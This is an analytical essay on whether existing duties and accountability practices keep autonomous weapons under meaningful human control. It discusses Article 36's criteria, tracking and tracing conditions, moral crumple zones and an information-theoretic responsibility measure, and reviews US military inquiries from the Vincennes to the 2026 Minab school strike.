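A captain who launches a munition with no radio link is responsible for the launch, but for the next half hour he can't change what the munition does. A person is in control of a weapon if they can make its behaviour follow their decisions. Anyone who argues that existing duties keep weapons under human control therefore has to show that the people who hold those duties can do this.

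Control comes in degrees. The captain has some through the limits he sets before the launch, and a working link would give him more. But if he decides to spare buses and the munition still hits those with luggage racks, he doesn't control whether it spares those buses, however clear his orders were.

### Article 36's four elements

Diplomats usually call the standard they are looking for "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group starts from the premises that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts him, without understanding what is going on, isn't really in control either. Critics complain that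 "meaningful" is vague. The group replies that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments work out what people must be able to do.

Its own proposal has four elements:

- The technology is predictable and reliable, and its users can understand how it works.
- The user has accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place.
- A person makes a timely decision to attack and, if the weapon operates for long, can step in.
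- A framework of accountability covers the commander and also the people who make and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

Article 36 also argues that a larger area or a longer search always means less control when the surroundings are equally complex. That condition matters because a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. People and vehicles come and go in ways the commander can't anticipate, and his own aims may change. So a captain who lets his munition search for an hour instead of half an hour gives up some control, even though the munition and his duties haven't changed. Anyone can check this without deciding who would be to blame for a mistake.

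The group Article 36 argues that humanitarian law requires human judgement over each attack, but that one "attack" may include several strikes. An army could exploit this by treating a week-long hunt across a province as a single attack. A general could then make every judgement the rule required while knowing almost nothing about the individual strikes. This is partly why the group doesn't think national weapons reviews are enough, since reviewers would be applying a test that the use of these weapons had helped to loosen. It admits that the law alone doesn't settle how much a single attack may cover.

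Human Rights Watch (2016) uses the term similarly, to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. This includes when, where and how people use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and its effects, but not who is held responsible for the weapon afterwards.

### Tracking and tracing

Engineers can't design for a standard that nobody has spelled out. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of such control by adapting the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people control their own actions. On that account, the process behind an action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone whose fear of open spaces stops her from going outside to help an injured neighbour lacks this control, even though the fear is in her own mind. Santoni de Sio and van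 den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the captain wants to destroy rocket launchers and spare buses, the munition must attack when the vehicle is a launcher and hold off when it is a bus, and it must be built so that it would also have done this in situations that never came up. One example of failure is an image classifier that had learnt to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A munition that recognises launchers by a shape on the roof has the same defect, because a luggage rack could have that shape. In a country where buses have no luggage racks,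 it could complete 5,000 attacks without error, but nobody would have had control over what it would do to a bus with one.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the weapon to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

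Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then apply these conditions to a view very close to the argument from existing duties. Mark Roorda had suggested that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack, provided commanders follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Commanders would then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and one who used it elsewhere would clearly be at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody has to be close to the strike, and that a person's place in a recognised system of duties helps determine whether she is in control and can fairly be held responsible. But they see no reason to assume that current practices will be enough for any future weapon.

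Their reason is that a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that she does. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using one, including whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. A general might be responsible for all of these but able to judge only one or two.

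The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, so they could be those of a programmer or a legislator. If a parliament required all munitions to avoid schools, and a captain's munition turned away from a school against his wishes, the munition would meet the condition even though the captain couldn't make it do what he wanted. That may be a very good arrangement, but it means that humans can be in control of a weapon when its commander is not.

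### When "in control" just means "responsible"

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, where she proposes that commanders authorise a machine's actions in advance, describes a looser usage. People sometimes count as being in meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for the decisions they make with AI. She doesn't claim that this settles what control is, but if it did, the argument would become very short:

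1. People control a weapon if somebody is responsible for what it does.
2. Existing practices make somebody responsible for what it does.
3. So people control it.

The conclusion follows only because the first line defines control in terms of responsibility. Suppose a ministry discovers that nobody is responsible for a swarm, so it signs an order making a colonel responsible. By this definition, the swarm is now under control, although it runs the same software and will hit the same vehicles. People who live near the battlefield want to know whether the swarm will hit their bus, and they can't learn that from the order.

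A less obvious way to infer control is from blame. Under the control requirement, a captain is fairly to blame for a strike only if he had some control over it, or at least over the risk. This inference is valid but offers little reassurance, because we would have to establish that he had control before we could know that the blame was fair. It also concerns blame, whereas the first step of the argument was about duties, which a person can have without any control.

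Campaigners generally reason from control to responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the political debate the principle that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and "thus morally responsible" for them. Similarly, someone who steers a car is normally responsible for where it goes. But a person can be responsible for a car without steering it, as when an owner is fined because someone else parked it illegally.

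Both accounts above include some responsibility in their idea of control. Accountability is one of Article 36's elements, and the tracing condition requires somebody to see that she may have to answer for the weapon. But both accounts also require more than responsibility. Article 36's other three elements concern the weapon and what its user knows and can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the purpose of tracing is to ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent accidents, which is much more than finding someone to blame afterward.

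People who expect to be held responsible for a weapon may well try harder to control it. But if we included that expectation in the definition of control, we could no longer ask whether it has this effect.

### Four combinations

A person can be responsible, in control, both or neither. The captain is both if he has a working link, a clear picture from the munition and a minute to decide. He can call off the attack if he sees a bus, and his army can court-martial him if he doesn't bother to look. People who trust existing practices presumably have a case like this in mind.

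A person can control a weapon without being answerable for its use. In a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander knows that her weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what she wants, and that she is clearly culpable. Now suppose that her government approved of the attack, refuses to try her and keeps her away from foreign courts. She still deserves blame, but nobody can make her answer for what she did, and her control over the weapon doesn't protect the people it was aimed at. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that meaningful control isn't enough to make a weapon morally acceptable, though they regard it as necessary.

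In another case, a weapon's programmers know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will take care of that. The commanders know they are responsible for its use, but they have had too little training and overestimate what it can do. No single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires, so there is arguably a responsibility gap.

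An army could quickly settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's strikes by ruling that the commander answers for all of them, whatever she knew. But the rule would not help her understand the weapon any better, so she would be responsible without being in control.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from designers and managers who may have had as much control as the operator, or more.

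A responsible person can lose control without any change in the rules. For decades, an American aviation regulation has made the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. Meanwhile, autopilots have taken over most of the flying, and in normal operation an Airbus's computers overrule a pilot's dangerous moves. Elish concludes that control has become distributed but responsibility has not. She isn't against automation, which she says has made flying significantly safer. But her example makes the second step of the argument less reassuring. The pilot's responsibility survived a great change in the machine, as defenders of that step would expect, but because it stayed the same, it no longer matches what pilots control.

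The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows how little information an operator may have. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make the mistake, but they were working in a control room that somebody else had designed.

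Elish's most recent example is the first pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to Fox News, the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine that she was moving into its path. The investigators' preliminary report, which Elish summarises, found the system had misclassified Herzberg. The car was a modified Volvo whose own automatic brakes would probably have stopped it in time, but they didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against Vasquez.

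Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but they later charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Motor Authority reports that federal investigators considered Vasquez's failure to monitor the road the main cause of the crash. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used, but watching the road was her job, and she had a steering wheel and a brake. She therefore had more control than a captain whose munition has no communication link. But she couldn't control how the system classified a woman with a bicycle, or whether the Volvo's automatic braking was available. The people who decided those things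 had at least as much influence on whether Herzberg lived, yet only Vasquez was sentenced in the criminal case. Someone may deserve part of the blame and still be a scapegoat for others who had more control. Her conviction also didn't make the car safer, whereas reconnecting the automatic braking would have.

Elish (2016) posted a draft of her paper two years before the crash, so she didn't invent the idea to fit it. She also doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians couldn't have known that the machine was malfunctioning. Elish expects crumple zones to form after sudden, highly publicized accidents. If an autonomous weapon hit a bus, a crumple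 zone might or might not form, because the strike might be in the news within hours, but the captain, like the technicians, might have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

### Measuring a person's share

Engineers have tried to put a number on how much difference an operator makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure an operator's causal responsibility, as opposed to his duties, with information theory, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a result that we know in advance carries none. For a machine that advises an operator, their formula is:

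share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, such as attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's output. The operator's share is 0 if we can always predict the outcome from the machine's output, and 1 if the output doesn't help us predict it at all.

Suppose the machine recommends an attack half the time, and the operator follows 95% of its recommendations, whether they are to attack or to hold fire. Half of the cases then end in an attack, so the total uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. Once we know the recommendation, the outcome still has a 5% chance of differing from it, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂(0.05) − 0.95 log₂(0.95), or about 0.29 bits. The operator's share of the total is therefore about 0.29. If he follows 99% of the recommendations,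 his share falls to about 0.08, even though his post, his duties and his authority to refuse are the same.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has some independent information and always makes the final decision. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, his share drops below 20%. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is, and such an operator would usually follow a much better machine. His share rises if he values the outcomes differently from the designers, for example if he considers a civilian death far worse than they did. In one comparison with a machine three times as good as the operator, a large difference of this kind raised his share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

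In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because he uses the same information in both cases. Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. That seems right for policies that require only a person's presence. However, the model leaves out time, and an operator with three seconds to stop an attack is clearly worse off than one whose weapon waits for approval.

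An operator can also have a high share without having control. One who ignores the machine and decides by tossing a coin scores 1, although his decisions have nothing to do with whether the vehicle is a launcher or a bus. An operator who checks every recommendation carefully and would reject any bad one, but never finds any, scores 0, the same as a colleague who approves everything without looking. The formula measures how much the outcomes vary independently of the machine, while control is an ability that the careful operator had but never needed to use.

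The measure also covers only the decision someone chooses to model. If the model begins when the machine makes its recommendation, it leaves out the commander who chose the area and the hour. A share of 0.08 is therefore a good reason to find out whether the operator would notice a bad recommendation, perhaps by slipping a few into his training, but it doesn't prove that people have lost control of the weapon.

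### Making control a duty

Defenders of existing practices can reasonably reply that people can have a duty to keep control of a weapon, as well as a duty to answer for the harm it does. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a campaign for robot arms control, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an unsupervised machine. An officer may delegate this decision to another person, whom he must then oversee, but not to a machine, because a machine isn't a responsible agent and can't consider what a human life is worth. Asaro thinks every use of lethal force requires an informed human decision, even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. In that case, he thinks the machines should advise the soldiers.

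Under such a duty, a commander does wrong by launching a weapon he can't control, whether or not it hits a bus. The duty also applies to designers, because Asaro thinks it irresponsible to build a system that makes people approve targets faster than they can think. A similar duty for test cars would have covered the people who relied on Vasquez alone to brake.

However, if a machine is much better than the operator at recognising buses, an operator who often overrules it will probably get more people killed, and one who never overrules it adds very little. Asaro could answer that a death nobody has considered is wrong in itself, regardless of how many people die. Many people will agree with him about a man shot in the street, but perhaps not about a missile coming towards a ship, where waiting for a human decision could kill the crew. He left open whether a treaty should exempt some defensive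 systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would relax the requirement further, because they don't think that control always requires a person to decide shortly before each attack.

The duty to keep control also has to exist. Asaro thinks humanitarian law already implies it, but he wanted a treaty to make it explicit, and governments haven't agreed with his reading. The American directive, for example, permits weapons that attack with nobody supervising them. Anyone who relies on this duty is therefore relying at least partly on a rule that many armies don't yet have.

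Even where the rule exists, someone has to be able to follow it. Asaro, quoted by Devitt, says the person who decides must be accountable and have "sufficient time to be deliberative", suitable training and good information. An army can make someone accountable by giving an order, but the time and information available depend on the weapon, the enemy and the place.

Van den Hoven argues that a pilot must check before flying whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, because he may have no choice but to rely on them once he is in the air. The pilot can't inspect everything himself, so the designers must make this check possible. A commander would need to make the same kind of check before accepting a swarm. If she found that her operators would have four seconds for each target, she could refuse the swarm or use it only where four seconds were enough.

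## How responsibility practices worked after past failures

Armies have often had to deal with weapons that hit the wrong thing, and official inquiries show what followed. It matters both whether the army punished anyone who had been careless, since the fear of punishment is supposed to make the next commander careful, and whether it corrected what had gone wrong. An army can do one without the other, for example by dismissing a captain but keeping the faulty software.

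The five cases below are all American, partly because the United States has published more about its mistakes than most countries. They are also famous, so responsibility practices were probably applied more thoroughly than they are after an ordinary strike. Two cases involved automated air defences, and the most recent involved software that helps people choose targets. In the other two, people chose the target themselves, so those cases test only how the military holds its own people to account.

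### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The ship had Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that can engage targets automatically, but this time people decided to fire. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, got no answer to their radio warnings, and told the captain, William Rogers, that it was descending towards them. He authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

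Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military's investigation, had the data tapes from the ship's computers, which showed that the airliner had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis had recorded this correctly, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had misread or misreported it. A machine acting on the same data might have spared the airliner, but nobody can be sure, because people had to identify the aircraft from the position and other data that Aegis recorded.

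Fogarty did not recommend punishing Rogers. One of the ship's officers faced a letter of censure, but the defence secretary decided against it. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. American courts rejected claims brought by the victims' relatives, but in 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

The military did better at correcting the system. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the displays needed improvement. The large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small one and calculate whether an aircraft was climbing. The Navy then funded years of research into how teams make decisions under stress, which produced new training methods and display designs. The military was less open about the captain's decisions before the shot. Crowe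 didn't publicly acknowledge that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters until 1992, after journalists had investigated.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot batteries used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq relied much more on automation. A Patriot's computers classify whatever its radar detects. Depending on the mode, the system either waits for an operator's approval or fires unless an operator stops it.

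On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

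The broad criteria were not unique to the Patriot. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that wider target profiles miss fewer real targets but typically include some unintended ones.

On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). The computers had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. The unit was keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution, and an officer ordered them made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

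The Army doesn't appear to have punished anyone for either attack, but it did learn a good deal about the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, a rate so low that ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem. But if the Patriots engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18 percent of their targets were friendly. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms, and the crews had learned to trust every alarm.

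The board called for giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. The Army made some technical changes and had John Hawley, a psychologist at its research laboratory, study how crews worked with the automation. Years later, Hawley complained that the Army had been more willing to fix equipment than to give crews the deeper training they needed to question it.

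Still, the wider record of automated air defences is fairly good. Navies have used Aegis and automatic guns since the early 1980s. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised weapons of this kind in 2015, and few fatal accidents are publicly known. This record is probably the best evidence that people can supervise autonomous weapons safely over a long period. But these weapons mostly defend against fast objects in places with few civilians, and crews leave the automatic modes off much of the time. Mistakes also happen when people decide whether to fire. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

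Bode and colleagues draw a much less favourable lesson from the same decades. Citing detailed studies of air defences, they argue that the operator's job has become both smaller and more complicated. Operators often don't understand how the system reaches its decisions, or don't know enough about the situation to question them. They think armed forces have come to treat this reduced control as appropriate without ever saying so. Bode and colleagues may well be right even though accidents are rare, because a weapon with an easy task can perform well under poor supervision.

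### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. They were looking for a different building that the Taliban had supposedly seized. According to Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and their data link had failed. When they entered the coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field, so they picked a large building nearby that seemed to match the description they had received from the ground. The hospital was on the military's list of protected sites, but the crew didn't have the list on board.

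The military disciplined sixteen people, with measures ranging from counselling and reprimands to removal from command. Nobody faced a criminal charge, because the investigators concluded that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by an independent international commission, but the inquiry needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments, and they didn't give it. Commanders retrained thousands of troops in the rules for attacks and told aircrews to load critical information, such as the locations of protected sites, before take-off.

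The Kabul drone strike took place on 29 August 2021, three days after a bomber killed 13 American service members at the airport. Operators followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing another bomb. Their missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other people, including seven children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake in September, a week after The New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi had been loading water containers.

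Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case. He found that the team had interpreted whatever it saw as confirming its suspicion, and that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but he found no violation of the law of war. In December, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

Said recommended giving someone on such teams the job of challenging what the others believe. Austin went further in August 2022 with a plan to reduce civilian harm throughout the armed forces, which created a centre and specialist posts. Kabul was one of several reasons for the plan, but no other case in this section led to such a broad attempt at correction.

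### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from just over 150 to about 180, most of them children. The school had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite images examined by Amnesty International, which show that a wall separated the two by 2016 at the latest. The school also had its own website.

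A Tomahawk aimed at coordinates that people have approved isn't an autonomous weapon, but earlier steps in the targeting were automated by the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, ranks possible targets and recommends weapons. Planners can use it to do in minutes what once took hours or days, and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important ones. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans kept the final decision. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided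 on its own to attack the school.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the details come from officials who spoke to journalists. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility in 2026. The administration's order for an overwhelming first assault had left little time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

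Bloomberg's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, said that some staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in it. If both statements are accurate, people approved targets assuming that the software had done a check that Palantir never committed to providing.

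CNN's sources gave a different account, summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the targeting software did warn people to verify old intelligence again, but officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if staff had got used to dismissing one kind of warning while trusting the software to catch everything else. But the remedy for the problem in the first account would be software that detects more, while the remedy for the second would be a rule that nobody may skip a warning without giving a reason.

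Officials have mostly blamed people for the strike. They told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. It's reasonable to conclude that people made the mistakes, but automation could still have contributed, because people may skip a check if they believe the software has already done it.

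The military investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, said the report was delayed by the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and it doesn't appear to have come out by the end of November. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so it could presumably delay the deadline by not finishing.

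A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council was quicker, concluding in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's finding that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

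Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission did not claim that anyone knew children were inside. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for some war crimes, so a court might not reach the same conclusion. The finding isn't binding, and the State Department said it gave the mission's report no credibility.

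The Pentagon has not announced any punishment. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) argues that the strike can't be dismissed as a blameless mistake. Meanwhile, a source told Bloomberg that Palantir had already built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Such a comparison might have caught this mistake, but it would also give busy staff another reason to assume the software had checked the target.

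### Punishing people

Kunduz, where more than a few people were disciplined, is the only one of these cases publicly known to have led to any discipline. Ordinary strikes seem to lead to even less. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan obtained the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. None of the records she received included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

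Many of the 1,300 reports may not have involved a guilty person, because the military rejected most of them, accepting only about 200 as credible, and a careful commander can lawfully cause civilian deaths. If one in 100 of those 200 strikes involved carelessness that deserved punishment, and investigators always detected it, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If the rate were one in 50, the chance would be under 2 percent. The absence of any finding is therefore compatible with carelessness being rare.

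We would also expect this if hardly anyone looked for carelessness. Khan found that investigators almost never visited the site or interviewed survivors. They mainly had to establish whether the military had killed civilians, and much less often whether someone should have known better. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, but either way, a commander who read them would conclude that he was very unlikely to be punished for killing civilians by mistake.

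Soldiers can face consequences other than formal punishment. The Kunduz reprimands probably ended some careers, and an officer may dread an investigation even if he expects it to clear him. Many soldiers also care about civilians regardless of their careers. But according to the argument from existing duties, people will be careful because they expect to answer for the result, and the evidence for that claim is weak.

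### Correcting the system

Responsibility practices have a better, though uneven, record of correcting faults. The inquiries into the Vincennes and the Patriots identified specific faults in displays, software and training, and the armed forces worked on at least some of them. They did this without punishing anyone, which may have helped. Aviation safety investigators have long argued that people are more candid about mistakes when they don't expect blame. If that is also true of soldiers, an army may sometimes have to give up punishing someone to find out what went wrong with a weapon.

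The Patriot missiles killed British and American airmen. Britain had its own reasons to investigate and publish, and American pilots had to fly past the same batteries the next day. The families of the Afghan and Iranian victims had no comparable influence. In the Kabul case, the Pentagon corrected its account only after a newspaper had done much of the investigating. Militaries will probably fix an autonomous weapon quickly if it hits friendly troops, but that is less certain if it hits foreign civilians.

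Corrections can also be too narrow. The gunship's crew at Kunduz didn't have a list identifying the building as a hospital, and just over ten years later the planners at Minab didn't have a note that their target might no longer be military. In both cases somebody in the American armed forces knew enough to prevent the attack, but that knowledge didn't reach the crew or the planners. Giving aircrews better information before take-off was a sensible remedy for Kunduz, but it didn't help the planners at Minab, who relied on a different database to target a cruise missile.

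Some corrections don't last. Austin's plan after Kabul put specialists in civilian protection into the military's commands, but the Pentagon cut such staff before Minab. Nobody can say whether those specialists would have noticed the school. A software fix is harder to lose because it applies to every copy and stays in place when its author changes jobs. But a software fault can also affect every copy until somebody finds it.

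### Whether machines would make accountability worse

Records like these support Patrick Taylor Smith's argument, made in reply to critics of autonomous weapons, that deaths for which nobody is held accountable are already routine in war. Dan Saxon, quoted by Oimann, similarly finds it ironic that critics worry about accountability for autonomous drones "when we tolerate similar gaps for other kinds of complex weaponry".

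The record of past failures is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons only because nobody would answer for their mistakes. The Kabul strike had a human crew, hours of video and a named chain of command, and still nobody was punished. It's hard to argue that a machine would have left Ahmadi's family with much less accountability. A machine might even leave better evidence, since Fogarty used the tapes from the Vincennes to establish that the crew's account was wrong.

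Smith compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, and Saxon compares them with other complex weapons. Anyone who relies on existing practices to keep future weapons under control has to show that those practices work, and the claim that they already fail for both soldiers and other complex weapons counts against this.

The reply also leaves out restraints other than accountability. A pilot may hold her fire because she sees children, even if she wouldn't be punished for shooting. This restraint is unreliable, and it didn't prevent the strike in Kabul. The designers of an autonomous weapon would have to build in a substitute, and they too have less reason to do so carefully if accountability is weak.

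Finally, responsibility practices that fail at the same rate as before can still allow more harm if armies carry out more strikes. Suppose human crews hit the wrong target in one of every 100 strikes, and a new weapon does so in one of every 200. If the weapon is so cheap and quick that an army carries out 10,000 strikes instead of 1,000, the number of wrong strikes rises from ten to 50. Accountability for each mistake would be no worse than before, but investigators who had struggled with ten cases would now have 50.

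## Whether people could still carry out their duties with future weapons

Past inquiries give little reason to think that fear of punishment keeps commanders careful. Besides this claim about motive, the argument's fourth step claims that duty-holders will be able to keep autonomous weapons within human limits. Even a commander who badly wants to spare civilians can do so only if she can foresee roughly what her weapon will do, understand it well enough to know when to distrust it, and intervene if it goes wrong.

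A commander can sometimes carry out her duties while lacking one of three abilities: predicting what a weapon will do, understanding how it works, and stopping it. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell, but they know roughly where it will land. A ship's crew may have little idea how their gun's software tracks a missile, but they can switch the gun off. Problems arise when a commander lacks one ability and nothing makes up for it. A swarm that learns from experience and loses its radio link over a town could leave her with none of the three.

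Bächle and Bareis (2025) caution in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons completely beyond human control are still largely a conceptual possibility and not a military reality. That is probably right, but even a weapon that people partly control can make a particular duty impossible to carry out. For example, a commander may be able to choose which valley to send a weapon to but be unable to call off its attack on a bus, even though she has a duty to do so.

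### What tests can tell a commander

Commanders rely mostly on other people's tests to foresee what a weapon will do. The loitering munition described earlier supposedly hits the wrong thing once in 1,000 attacks. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than that, testers would need about 3,000 attacks in a row without a mistake, because a weapon that errs once in 1,000 attacks has about a 5 percent chance (0.999^3,000) of getting through that many by luck. To establish a rate of one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. Few armies could afford to fly so many real munitions, so they would do much of the testing in simulation, which is cheap but can't reveal a problem like the luggage racks if nobody thought to include them, however many attacks are simulated.

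Even an accurate error rate holds only for conditions like those of the tests. Suppose the munition mistakes every bus with a luggage rack for a rocket launcher and makes no other mistakes. If one vehicle in 1,000 at the test site is such a bus, the munition will misidentify one vehicle in 1,000. If the army then moves it to a region where one vehicle in 20 is such a bus, it will misidentify one in 20, even though its software and certificate haven't changed.

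In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood argues that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when a particular person uses it, rather than whether it is reliable in general. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a swamp and perhaps even more often in a sandy desert, but a marine who regularly clears out the sand will have less trouble than a novice. A sandstorm can make a system unreliable even if it worked well an hour before. Wood concludes that tests can't support a blanket verdict against autonomous weapons, but can help people decide where to use them.

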